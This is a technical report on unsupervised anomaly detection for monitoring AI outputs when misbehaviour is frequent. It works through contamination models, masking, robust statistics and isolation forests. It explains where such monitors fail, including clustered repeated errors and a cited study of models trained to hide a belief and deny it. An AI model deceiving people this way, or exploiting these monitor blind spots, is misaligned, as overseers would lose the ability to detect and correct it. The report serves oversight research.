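# Can unsupervised anomaly detection catch misbehaving AI outputs when misbehaviour is common?

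## What an anomaly detector is and what it assumes

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not resemble the rest of a data set. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, factories to spot machines about to fail, and network operators to find intruders. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Most methods are unsupervised, meaning they need no examples labelled "bad". An engineer fits a model of normal data and treats large deviations from it as suspect, so in principle the method can catch a fault that nobody has seen before.

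In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) proposed using anomaly detectors to warn human operators of hazards and to flag misuse. They compared running powerful AI systems to running nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, where operators depend on early warnings. For misuse, they reasoned that malicious users have an incentive to try strategies that defenders have not seen. They also wanted the detectors to raise few false alarms, because operators who receive too many stop responding.

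Their case was about unfamiliar events, but misbehaviour by a language model can be familiar. A misbehaving output is an answer or a sequence of actions that is harmful, deceptive or false, or that cheats on the task, and a model may produce the same one thousands of times. The anomaly rate, π, is the share of misbehaving outputs among all those being screened. Whether a method for finding unusual things still works when π is large depends on what it measures, what data it starts from, and what its designers assumed.

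### From text to scores to flags

Detectors work on numbers, so the text must first be converted into numbers. The simplest way is to measure hand-picked features of an output, such as its length or how many commands an AI agent ran. A richer way is to use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Similar texts get similar lists. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) describes the usual procedure. An embedding model produces one list for each token (a word or piece of a word). A pooling step then merges these lists into one, by averaging them or keeping only the last, and a standard anomaly detector is applied to the result. The mid-sized open models in the benchmark convert every text into 4,096 numbers.

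Engineers with access to the model can also use its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Activations may carry traces of misbehaviour that the finished text lacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some separated good behaviour from bad very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

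The detector then gives each item an anomaly score, higher meaning more unusual. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* has a compact example. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the researchers fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the features of a set of reference answers. They scored each new answer x by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre:

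√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single feature this is just the number of standard deviations between x and the mean.

The detector flags any item that scores above a threshold, and the flagged item is either sent to a reviewer or blocked. A detector can fail because it ranks items badly or because its threshold is badly placed, and it helps to measure the two separately. The standard measure of the ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random anomaly scores above a random good item. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, good items tend to score as more suspicious than bad ones.

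Three more numbers describe how well a detector works at a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of misbehaving outputs that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are misbehaving.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a detector when anomalies are common. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) used 238 biographies written by GPT-3, an early language model, to test a detector based on similarity of meaning. Of these biographies, 92% contained false statements. The detector's accuracy was 91.6%, but it flagged half of the correct biographies, and a rule that flagged every text would have scored about the same.

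### Three ways to fit a detector

The most important choice is which data stand for "normal".

An engineer can fit the detector to a trusted sample that contains only good behaviour. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, calls this novelty detection. The detector compares every new output with the same fixed sample, so an output's score does not depend on how many others misbehave. It can detect anomalies even when they form a dense cluster, as long as the cluster lies where the trusted sample has few points. However, such a sample is hard to get. Ruff and colleagues consider it rather rare in practice to have data that are entirely and confidently normal.

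It is much easier to collect a mixed pool, meaning unlabelled data with both good and misbehaving outputs, and fit the detector to that. Scikit-learn calls this outlier detection. Contamination is the share of anomalies in the data used for fitting, and it equals the anomaly rate if operators fit the detector to the same outputs they want to screen. According to the scikit-learn page, anomalies "cannot form a dense cluster" in outlier detection, because the available methods look for them where data are sparse. If anomalies do cluster, they can shift what the detector treats as normal, causing it to miss anomalies (masking) or flag good items (swamping).

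The threshold can also cause problems with a mixed pool. The library lets users set it by guessing the contamination, which is the share of the pool that is misbehaving. If the guess is 5% and the true figure is 40%, the detector flags only the 5% of outputs it scores as most anomalous, so even a perfect ranking catches at most one in eight misbehaving outputs.

Papers do not always make clear which of these two fits their results concern. Ruff and colleagues complain that earlier papers used "semi-supervised" for learning from normal examples alone. Le, Patra and Ben Taieb (2023) point out in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* that one-class methods (which learn a boundary around a single class of data) often assume that an unlabelled training set is all normal, and they call that assumption impractical.

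It is also possible to use both kinds of data together. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, train an ordinary classifier to tell the trusted sample from the mixed pool, subject to a cap on false alarms. This looks odd at first, since the pool is full of good outputs too. The reason it works takes two lines. Let g(x) be the density of good outputs at a point x, meaning how thickly they lie there, and let m(x) be the density of misbehaving ones. The density of the pool is then

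p(x) = (1 − π) g(x) + π m(x)

and dividing by g(x) gives

p(x)/g(x) = (1 − π) + π · m(x)/g(x).

The ratio on the left compares two samples that the engineer has. The ratio m(x)/g(x) would best separate bad outputs from good, but nobody can compute it without labelled anomalies. The two ratios rise together, so they rank outputs identically for any π above zero, and nobody needs to know π. Misbehaviour therefore shows up wherever the pool is denser than expected from the trusted sample. Blanchard and colleagues stress that they do not assume anomalies are rare, but they do assume that the good outputs in the pool follow the same distribution as the trusted sample. If users have started asking about a new topic since that sample was collected, the pool will be denser there too, and the classifier will flag harmless answers.

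### Few, different and bad

Using an anomaly detector to monitor for misbehaviour usually means assuming that anomalies are few, that they differ from normal data in the available features, and that unusual outputs are bad. Any of these assumptions can be false for AI outputs.

Methods that assume anomalies are rare usually also assume they are scattered. According to Ruff and colleagues, several well-known methods implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely to appear anywhere in the data space, rather than in clusters. In network security, Leung and Leckie (2005) warned in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection* that a clustering detector will have trouble with a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with traffic, because the attack records are about as numerous as the normal ones.

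Copies of one language model can cause the same problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which gpt-4.1, now an old model, answered graduate-level multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least four fifths of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. If 45 of the 50 copies chose the same wrong option, a detector fitted to all 50 answers would flag the other five, including any that were correct.

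Pooling the outputs of different models doesn't reliably solve this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models from four developers for code and found 104 names of non-existent software packages that all five had invented. An attacker who registers such a name can use it to distribute malware. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that are individually accurate, and between models from the same developer.

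Even choosing models from different families helps little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that when pairs of open models judged the same claims, both models in a pair accepted about 13% of the false ones. When verdicts were taken from the models' activations, pairing across families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activations, and raised it slightly with another.

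The assumption that anomalies differ from normal data fails when a bad output looks just like a good one. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models at the UK AI Security Institute to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model believes that its user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when it translates the user's sentences into French. When asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender, which is also what an honest model would say.

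Detectors that read activations or word probabilities had done well on models instructed to lie, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. On the trained liars, the detectors' accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, even though they had learned from labelled lies, which an unsupervised detector does not have. A judge model that read the liars' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

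Sometimes bad outputs differ from good ones, but the chosen features don't capture the difference. In Sinha's tests, a similarity-based detector caught about 95% of false answers made by swapping answers between questions, with no false alarms. When ChatGPT wrote the false answers, a threshold that caught the same share also flagged every correct answer. A small language model acting as judge caught 67% of the false answers with 7% false alarms, so the text did contain evidence that they were false. Xiao and Fan found something similar when they treated positive film reviews as normal and negative ones as anomalies. On IMDB reviews, average AUROC stayed between 0.44 and 0.56 for all 33 embeddings they tried, and on a second collection, of single sentences from reviews, the best embedding reached only 0.72. The best embedding reached 0.98 when the anomalies were encyclopaedia entries on a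 different subject. Embeddings like these capture a text's topic far better than its sentiment, and detectors that use them have the same weakness.

The last assumption, that unusual means bad, is the easiest to break. A coding assistant that solves a routine problem with a correct but rarely used algorithm has produced a harmless anomaly. The same problem arises less obviously with trusted samples. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, the reference data were honest answers to easy questions, because people can check those. The test was to distinguish dishonest from honest answers to hard questions, both of which differ from the reference data. A detector that reacted only to difficulty would flag both equally. Hendrycks and colleagues had already listed separating hazardous anomalies from nuisances as an open research problem in 2021.

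### How the anomaly rate changes precision

Suppose that all three assumptions hold well enough for a detector to reach 90% recall with a 5% false-alarm rate. How many of its flags are correct still depends on the anomaly rate:

precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.05(1 − π))

For 10,000 outputs this gives:

| Anomaly rate | Misbehaving outputs | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
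| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 3,600 | 300 | 92% |

At an anomaly rate of 0.1%, reviewers open more than fifty false alarms for every real case, which causes the fatigue that Hendrycks and colleagues worried about. At 40%, nearly every flag is a real case. A monitor is therefore more useful when misbehaviour is common, provided that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. AUROC does not reflect this effect, because it compares a random anomaly with a random good item regardless of how many there are of each.

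Whether the proviso holds depends on how the detector is fitted. If it is fitted to a trusted sample, a rise in π leaves it unchanged, and the table stays roughly accurate as long as the kind of misbehaviour stays the same. A rise in π does affect a detector fitted to a mixed pool, because it changes the data that define normal, so the 90% and the 5% may both change.

### A running example

A small artificial data set illustrates that movement with numbers. It contains 1,000 outputs, with one feature measured for each. The good outputs centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The misbehaving outputs centre on 6 with a standard deviation of only 0.2, because they are near-copies of a single mistake. The groups barely overlap, so someone who knew about both could draw a line at 4.5 and make almost no errors. A detector's failure on these data would therefore not be due to the choice of feature.

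The anomaly rate is 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%, so 10, 100, 400 or 600 of the thousand outputs misbehave. At 60%, most outputs misbehave, and the good ones are the outliers.

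## What statistical theory says about mixed data

Statisticians worked on mixed data long before language models existed, mainly to protect averages from faulty measurements. Peter Huber proposed the standard description in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a 1964 paper that Springer reprinted in 1992. In Huber's contamination model, the pool is a blend of two distributions:

P = (1 − π) P_good + π P_bad

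P_good is the distribution of good outputs, and P_bad is the distribution of misbehaving ones. P_bad can be any distribution, so the anomalies may be scattered, clustered or exact copies of one another. HaloScope, a detector of false statements by language models, starts from the same equation.

### Why a mixed pool has no unique labelling

Suppose an engineer collects enough outputs to know P exactly. At an anomaly rate of 40%, the running example has a wide hump of 600 outputs around 0 and a narrow spike of 400 at 6. The hump could be good outputs and the spike a repeated mistake. The spike could instead be the one correct answer, which the model words almost identically every time, and the hump 600 assorted errors. Or all 1,000 outputs could be good, with users asking two kinds of question. P is the same in all three cases, so collecting more outputs would measure the hump and the spike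 more precisely without showing which case is true.

The usual approach is to assume that π is below one half and call the larger component good. According to *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009), most robust statistical methods do this, looking for cases from the minority component and reducing their influence. The approach has no basis if π may exceed one half, because swapping the names P_good and P_bad and replacing π with 1 − π leaves P unchanged. A pool with 60% misbehaviour is therefore indistinguishable from some other pool with 40%. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a clear example in which half of the data are real and the other half are fakes with the same distribution shifted by a large amount, so no method can tell which half is real.

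Assumptions about the data's shape help when anomalies make up less than half the sample, but they don't remove the one-half barrier. Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, assume that the good values follow a bell curve and that each anomaly is a shifted value with the same bell-shaped noise. With enough data, an analyst can then locate the centre of the good values as precisely as desired, provided that the number of anomalies stays below half the sample size n by a margin that grows faster than √n. In Huber's model, which doesn't restrict the anomalies' values, some error remains however large the sample if anomalies make up a fixed share of it. Kotekal and Gao's result doesn't cover near-copies of one mistake, such as the cluster at 6. That cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is impossible if every anomaly carries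 noise with a standard deviation of 1.

### Masking in numbers

The simplest detector for one feature measures how many standard deviations each output lies from the mean. In the running example, the mean of the pool is 6π and the variance is

(1 − π) · 1 + π · 0.04 + 36 π(1 − π).

The last term comes from the gap between the two groups, and it soon dominates. At 10% the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.90 + 0.004 + 3.24 = 4.14, so the standard deviation is 2.04. The cluster at 6 therefore lies 5.4 / 2.04 = 2.7 standard deviations from the mean.

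A more careful engineer would replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the distances from the median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. This table gives the distance of each group's centre from the pool's centre under both methods:

| Anomaly rate | Misbehaving, by mean and SD | Good, by mean and SD | Misbehaving, by median and MAD | Good, by median and MAD |
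|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1 | 0.05 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 |

A common rule flags any output more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 1% of 1,000 outputs are misbehaving, the rule catches all ten. At 10% it catches almost none of the hundred, although ranking outputs by their distance from the mean still works almost perfectly and a lower threshold would find them. At 40% the ranking is worse too, with an AUROC of about 0.88. At 60% the AUROC is about 0.12, because most good outputs are now further from the mean than the misbehaving ones.

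More extreme anomalies would not escape the masking. If the cluster lies a distance D from the good outputs, it lies D(1 − π) from the mean, and the gap alone contributes D²π(1 − π) to the variance. D cancels, so the cluster's distance in standard deviations is always below

√((1 − π)/π).

At π = 10% this cap is exactly 3, so the three-standard-deviation rule can never flag a mistake that makes up a tenth of the pool, however extreme the mistake is.

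The median and MAD do much better when 10% of outputs are bad, but still do badly at 40%. The median depends only on how many outputs lie on each side of it. When 400 of the 1,000 outputs are at 6, the 500 below the median must all be good, so the median is five sixths of the way through the 600 good outputs, at 0.97. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, derive the same figure and a formula for the MAD, which gives a scaled value of 2.88 here. The cluster's score is therefore (6 − 0.97)/2.88, or about 1.75.

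When 60% of outputs misbehave, the median moves inside the spike and the scaled MAD shrinks to 0.58. A cutoff of 3 now flags essentially all 400 good outputs (swamping) and none of the 600 misbehaving ones (masking). The robust method gives far more extreme scores here than the mean and standard deviation do.

### What a 50% breakdown point guarantees

Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to contamination by its breakdown point, the smallest share of arbitrary values that can push the estimate to infinity. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives a breakdown point of one half for the median and 1/(N + 1) for the mean of N observations, because a single extreme value is enough to push the mean to infinity. One half is the highest possible breakdown point for estimators that shift by the same amount as the data when a constant is added to every value. Above one half,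 the contaminating values can be mistaken for the good ones.

The median stays finite until half the pool is bad, but this does not guarantee that a detector built on it works until then. Klooster and Nielsen simulated samples in which 20% of the values lay above the largest good one. The median was off by about 0.32 standard deviations with 25, 100 and 400 observations, so more data did not reduce the error. They also proved that extreme contamination inflates the MAD, which lowers every anomaly's score.

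In the running example, a cutoff of three units stops flagging the cluster at an anomaly rate of about 7.5% with the mean and standard deviation, and at about 30% with the median and MAD, which is still well below 50%. Because of its high breakdown point, the robust detector will catch anomalies at any rate below 50% if they are extreme enough. The cluster, which lies at 6 in the example, would have to lie beyond 9.6 at a rate of 40% and beyond about 20 at 49%. With the mean and standard deviation, no distance would be enough at either rate.

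Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, propose a more informative measure than the classical breakdown point, namely the share of observations an adversary must change to move an estimate by a chosen finite amount. As that amount grows without limit, the measure approaches the classical breakdown point. For a large sample from a bell curve, changing about 19% of the values can move the median by half a standard deviation, and changing 34% can move it by a full standard deviation. An engineer who knows how far misbehaving outputs lie from good ones can use such figures to work out how much contamination a given threshold can tolerate.

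Another approach, least trimmed squares, searches directly for a core of good data. It picks the h observations with the smallest variance and treats them as normal. In Klooster and Nielsen's simulations with 20% contamination and bell-shaped good data, its bias was close to zero once samples reached 100. But someone must supply or estimate h, and if h is too low, the method can select a tight cluster of bad data. In the running example with 40% misbehaviour, it finds the good outputs when h is 600, but if a cautious engineer sets h to 400, it selects the 400 misbehaving near-copies.

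Using many features can make contamination worse. The contamination model treats each output as wholly good or wholly bad, but errors may affect single features. If each of 20 features is wrong in a random 5% of outputs, 64% of outputs contain at least one wrong value. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* shows that standard estimators with high breakdown points perform poorly under this kind of contamination when there are many features.

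### Why knowing the density exactly is not enough

The median and MAD are crude summaries of the pool, but even knowing its exact density at every point would not solve the problem. Suppose the engineer flags outputs where this density is low. The height of a bell curve's peak is proportional to its share of the data divided by its standard deviation, so in the running example the spike's peak is proportional to π/0.2 and the hump's to 1 − π. Once π exceeds one sixth, the spike is taller, and the typical near-copy counts as the most normal output in the pool.

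Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, identify a more general problem, which applies even to the density of a trusted sample. Density measures how much data there is per unit of space, so it depends on how the engineer chose to measure the outputs. If an invertible function f re-encodes a feature x, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

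Stretching the axis fivefold around 6 raises the spike's standard deviation from 0.2 to 1 and cuts its height to a fifth. At an anomaly rate of 40%, the spike is then lower than the hump, so the near-copies look less normal than typical good outputs. The stretching is reversible and does not change the outputs themselves.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a detector should flag the same points however the data is encoded, just as a perfect classifier would assign the same labels. They prove that density-based detection instead depends heavily on the encoding. For almost any ranking of the points, some continuous and reversible re-encoding makes the density follow that ranking, and it only has to alter one feature. Another re-encoding makes the density the same everywhere, so that no point looks unusual. Requiring the features to follow a familiar distribution does not solve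 the problem, because in two or more dimensions a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

They illustrate this with an image made of near-black pixels and a few white ones. The near-blacks cover a thousand times as much volume in colour space as the whites, so the two groups have the same density, about 0.001, although white pixels are far rarer. A detector using the exact density flags one particular dark grey, which has a density of 0.0001, whereas people would pick out the white pixels.

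Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely choose features to defeat a detector, and their theorems rule out a guarantee without showing that density methods usually fail. But nobody designed the coordinates of an embedding so that density would track misbehaviour. Their proof does not apply to discrete data such as text, but a similar problem arises there because the probability of a text depends on arbitrary choices such as how to split it into tokens.

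Density-based anomaly detection needs an explicit assumption about where anomalies lie. Le Lan and Dinh suggest comparing the density of normal data with that of a background distribution. Re-encoding the data divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Flagging low density alone amounts to using a uniform background, and whether a background is uniform depends on the coordinates. The ratio is useful only if the background is a good guess about the anomalies. One of the options Le Lan and Dinh mention is a mixture that contains the normal data as one component, which is what a mixed pool is.

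### Combining a trusted sample with a mixed pool

Blanchard and colleagues make this comparison by training a classifier to separate a trusted sample from the pool. Their method can find misbehaviour that lies in the middle of the good outputs, where no single item would look unusual compared with either the trusted sample or the pool.

Suppose the misbehaving cluster in the running example were centred at 1 instead of 6, one standard deviation from the centre of the good outputs. A detector fitted to the trusted sample alone would give these outputs a score of 1 and not flag them. In the trusted sample, about 97 in every 1,000 good outputs fall between 0.8 and 1.2. At an anomaly rate of 1%, a pool of 1,000 would have about 103 outputs in that interval, and the six extra could easily be due to chance. At 40%, it would have about 331, far more than chance would produce. An engineer who flagged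 the whole interval would then catch 68% of the misbehaving outputs, and 82% of the flags would be correct.

More anomalies help here because they produce a larger excess over the trusted sample. Blanchard and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a classifier leaves a share L more of the pool unflagged than the best classifier allowed by the cap on false alarms, and exceeds that cap by ε. Then the share of misbehaving outputs it misses is above the best achievable by at most

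(L + (1 − π)ε) / π.

If L is 0.01 and ε is zero, the bound is 2.5 percentage points at π = 40%. At π = 1% it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. L tends to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sizes of the trusted sample and the pool, so a larger pool can make up for rare anomalies.

Experiments on 18 standard data sets showed the same pattern. Blanchard and colleagues compared a detector that used only the trusted sample with one that also used a pool, and they tested the second on fresh data. These AUROCs are typical of the extremes:

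| Data set | Trusted sample only | Pool with 0% anomalies | Pool with 10% | Pool with 20% | Pool with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 0.415 | 0.523 | 0.630 | 0.702 | 0.935 |
| Ionosphere | 0.256 | 0.520 | 0.618 | 0.695 | 0.926 |
| Thyroid | 0.985 | 0.590 | 0.786 | 0.889 | 0.966 |

On the splice and ionosphere data, the anomalies lay where good data were dense, so ranking by the trusted sample alone did worse than guessing. On the thyroid data, they lay in sparse regions, and the pool only added noise. Adding the pool improved the AUROC on 14 of the 18 data sets when half the pool was anomalous, but on only 7 when a tenth was. Some of these pools were very small, and at 10% the smallest held fewer than ten anomalies.

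Since operators may not know which case they are in, Blanchard and colleagues also tried a hybrid that adds uniformly scattered artificial points to the pool. When real anomalies are scarce, these points push the classifier towards flagging sparse regions, as an ordinary novelty detector does, but plentiful real anomalies outweigh them. With as many artificial points as pool items, the AUROC on the thyroid data was 0.852 when the pool contained no anomalies and 0.964 when half the pool was anomalous.

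### Estimating the anomaly rate

An operator will usually also want to know how often the model misbehaves. As shown earlier, the pool's density divided by the density g of good outputs equals (1 − π) + π · m(x)/g(x), where π is the anomaly rate and m is the density of misbehaving outputs. If good outputs occur in some region where misbehaving ones almost never do, the last term is practically zero there and the ratio falls to 1 − π. Subtracting the lowest value of the ratio from 1 then gives the anomaly rate. In the running example with 40% misbehaviour, the pool's density around 0 is 0.6 times that of the trusted sample, which gives the correct rate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

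For the estimate to be correct, P_bad must not be a mixture that includes P_good. Blanchard and colleagues call a P_bad that meets this condition a proper novelty distribution, and *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) calls the condition irreducibility. When it fails, part of the misbehaviour is statistically identical to good behaviour, and the estimated share of misbehaviour is too low. Suppose that 40% of outputs misbehave but a fifth of those look exactly like good ones. The ratio never drops below 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the estimate is 32%. One example is the model that hid its belief about its user's gender by giving the answer an honest model would give.

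When every item could have come from either class, the condition fails if the features take only finitely many values, but it can still hold for continuous features, because m(x)/g(x) can approach zero without reaching it. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that it fails in both cases, which is too sweeping. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives an example with two bell curves. In this report's terms, the condition holds if their centres differ and the misbehaving outputs are no more spread out than the good ones. Misbehaving outputs that are near-copies of one mistake meet the condition easily. If the misbehaving outputs instead had the same centre as the good ones and twice the standard deviation, m/g would never fall below one half, and a true misbehaviour rate of 40% would look like 20%.

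Even when the condition holds, the data can only bound π from below. Blanchard and colleagues construct a lower confidence bound on π that needs no assumptions about the shapes of the distributions. They also prove that no useful upper bound of that kind exists for continuous features, because anomalies can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from good data. An operator can therefore use this method to show that at least 10% of outputs misbehave, but not that at most 10% do.

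### When good outputs are the minority

Training a classifier takes a fairly large trusted sample. Charikar and colleagues study what can be learned with few or no trusted items when a share α = 1 − π of the pool is good and the rest could be anything, including data chosen by an adversary.

When α is below one half, the swap rules out a single reliable answer, but not a short list of answers of which at least one is nearly right. Charikar and colleagues call producing such a list "list-decodable learning". They show that an efficient algorithm can do this for the centre of the good data if those data have limited spread. Bad data that resemble the good can shift the estimated centre only a little, and the algorithm can separate bad data that differ a lot because they form their own groups. The list has only about 1/α entries because each candidate centre needs the support of roughly a share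 α of the pool.

With 60% misbehaviour in the running example, α is 0.4 and the list needs only two entries, one near 0 and one near 6. If only 10% of outputs were good, the list would have about ten entries. The candidates also become less precise as α falls, because their guaranteed error is proportional to σ√(log(2/α)/α), where σ bounds the spread of the good data. Ignoring a constant factor, that error is 2.0σ when 40% of outputs are good and 5.5σ when 10% are. The method needs a pool of at least d/α items, where d is the number of features, which is about 10,000 outputs for embeddings of 4,096 numbers and α = 0.4.

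Choosing from the list takes only a little outside information. In Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model, someone checks a few items and confirms that they are good. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and in some settings one item is enough. In the running example, a single verified output with a measurement near 0 would be enough to show that the hump is good. The engineer could then score every output by its distance from the hump's centre. The 600 near-copies at 6 would stand out, even though they are the majority, because they lie far from the good outputs. If the cluster were at 1, inside the hump, distance from the centre would not expose it, and the engineer would need enough trusted outputs to measure how dense that region ought to be.

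## How isolation, density and one-class detectors respond to common anomalies

Engineers usually screen data with an isolation forest, a nearest-neighbour method or a one-class method, all available in standard software libraries, rather than with a bare mean and standard deviation. In the running example, 10, 100, 400 or 600 of 1,000 outputs are near-copies of one mistake. The three kinds of detector fail on this example at quite different anomaly rates. Except where a trusted sample is used, the engineer fits each detector to the mixed pool of good and bad outputs.

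### Isolation forest

In *Isolation Forest*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) tried to isolate anomalies directly instead of modelling normal data. If a program repeatedly splits a data set at random, an item far from the rest will usually be alone after a few splits, while an item in a crowd will take many.

Each tree in the forest grows as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the pool.
2. Pick a feature at random, and a random split value between that feature's smallest and largest values.
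3. Send the items below the split value one way and the rest the other way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each part until every item is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

The usual settings are 100 trees and subsamples of 256 items. The path length h(x) is the number of splits between the top of a tree and item x. The forest averages it over all trees to get E[h(x)] and converts the average into a score:

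s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here n is the subsample size and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The term c(n) is the average path length for n evenly spread items, about 10.2 for a subsample of 256. An item with a path of average length scores 0.5, and items that are easier to isolate score closer to 1.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the expected path length exactly for data with one feature. Line up the items in order and look at the gaps between neighbours. A cut in a given gap lengthens an item's path only if no cut has already fallen between that gap and the item. The chance of this is

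(width of the gap) / (distance from the item to the far side of the gap),

and the expected path length is the sum of these chances over all gaps.

At an anomaly rate of 10%, a subsample of 256 contains about 26 near-copies. For a copy at 6, the wide gap between the two groups contributes almost 0.9 to the sum, and all the gaps among the good outputs together contribute about 1. Splitting the cluster off from the good outputs therefore takes roughly two splits. Separating a copy from the other 25 takes about c(26) = 5.7 more. The table repeats this calculation for the other rates, treating the items within each group as evenly spread:

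| Anomaly rate | Misbehaving items in the subsample | Path of a misbehaving output | Path of a good output | Score, misbehaving | Score, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 26 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 102 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 154 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

When copies make up 10% of the outputs, they still rank as more anomalous than nearly all good outputs, except a few in the tails. At 40%, it takes 8.4 splits just to separate one copy from the others, and the forest's scores no longer distinguish copies from good outputs. At 60%, the good outputs score as more anomalous than the copies.

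Making the mistake more extreme does little to help detection. If the cluster moved from 6 to 600, separating it would take one split instead of nearly two, and the path lengths at 40% would be 9.4 for the copies and 10.2 for the good outputs. The tightness of the cluster hardly matters either. Shrinking the cluster shrinks all its gaps in proportion, so the ratios in the formula stay the same. Isolating 102 copies therefore takes as many splits with a standard deviation of 0.002 as with 0.2.

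The forest would work well at the same anomaly rate of 40% if the anomalies were scattered. Suppose the 102 misbehaving outputs were spread evenly between −50 and 50, with the good outputs still around 0. Isolating a typical anomaly would then take eight or nine splits, and isolating a typical good output would take about 15, because the tree has to cut through anomalies on both sides before it reaches the good outputs in the middle.

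### Subsampling and the depth limit

Subsampling is the isolation forest's standard defence against contamination. Both *Malicious Overtones* (2019) and *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) credit it with reducing masking and swamping. It thins out the good items around an anomaly, and if the anomalies are rare enough, many subsamples contain only one of them or none.

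But a random subsample has the same anomaly rate as the pool, on average. Since c(m) grows roughly like 2 ln m, shrinking both groups by the same factor takes about the same number of splits off each path. Once a subsample contains more than a handful of copies, separating a good output from its group takes about

2 ln((1 − π)/π)

more splits than separating a copy from its group, whatever the subsample size. That lead is 4.4 splits at 10% and 0.8 at 40%. At 50% it is zero. In the running example, the extra split or so that it takes to detach the cluster uses up the lead slightly before 40%.

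Liu and colleagues also limit the depth of each tree to the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, which is eight splits for 256 items. Without a correction, a cluster of 102 copies and most of the good outputs would tie at eight. So the method adds c(m) to the path when a branch still contains m items at the limit, as an estimate of the missing splits. On average, this restores the path lengths in the table. Zheng and colleagues leave the limit out of their analysis because they think it does not change how the forest ranks items.

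### Theory for clustered anomalies, and SCiForest

Zheng and colleagues also worked out how far a cluster at the edge of the data must lie from the good items for the forest to detect all of it. The required distance grows in proportion to n₁²κ, where n₁ is the number of anomalies and κ is the ratio of the widest to the narrowest gap between neighbours inside the groups. If κ stays the same, ten times as many anomalies need a distance a hundred times as large. The theorem assumes that the anomalies' share of the data shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, so it does not cover constant rates such as 10% or 40%.

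Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, studied isolation forest scores as the sample size grows to infinity. In that limit, the method misses dense clusters of anomalies, but it still works when the training data contains only sparse anomalies.

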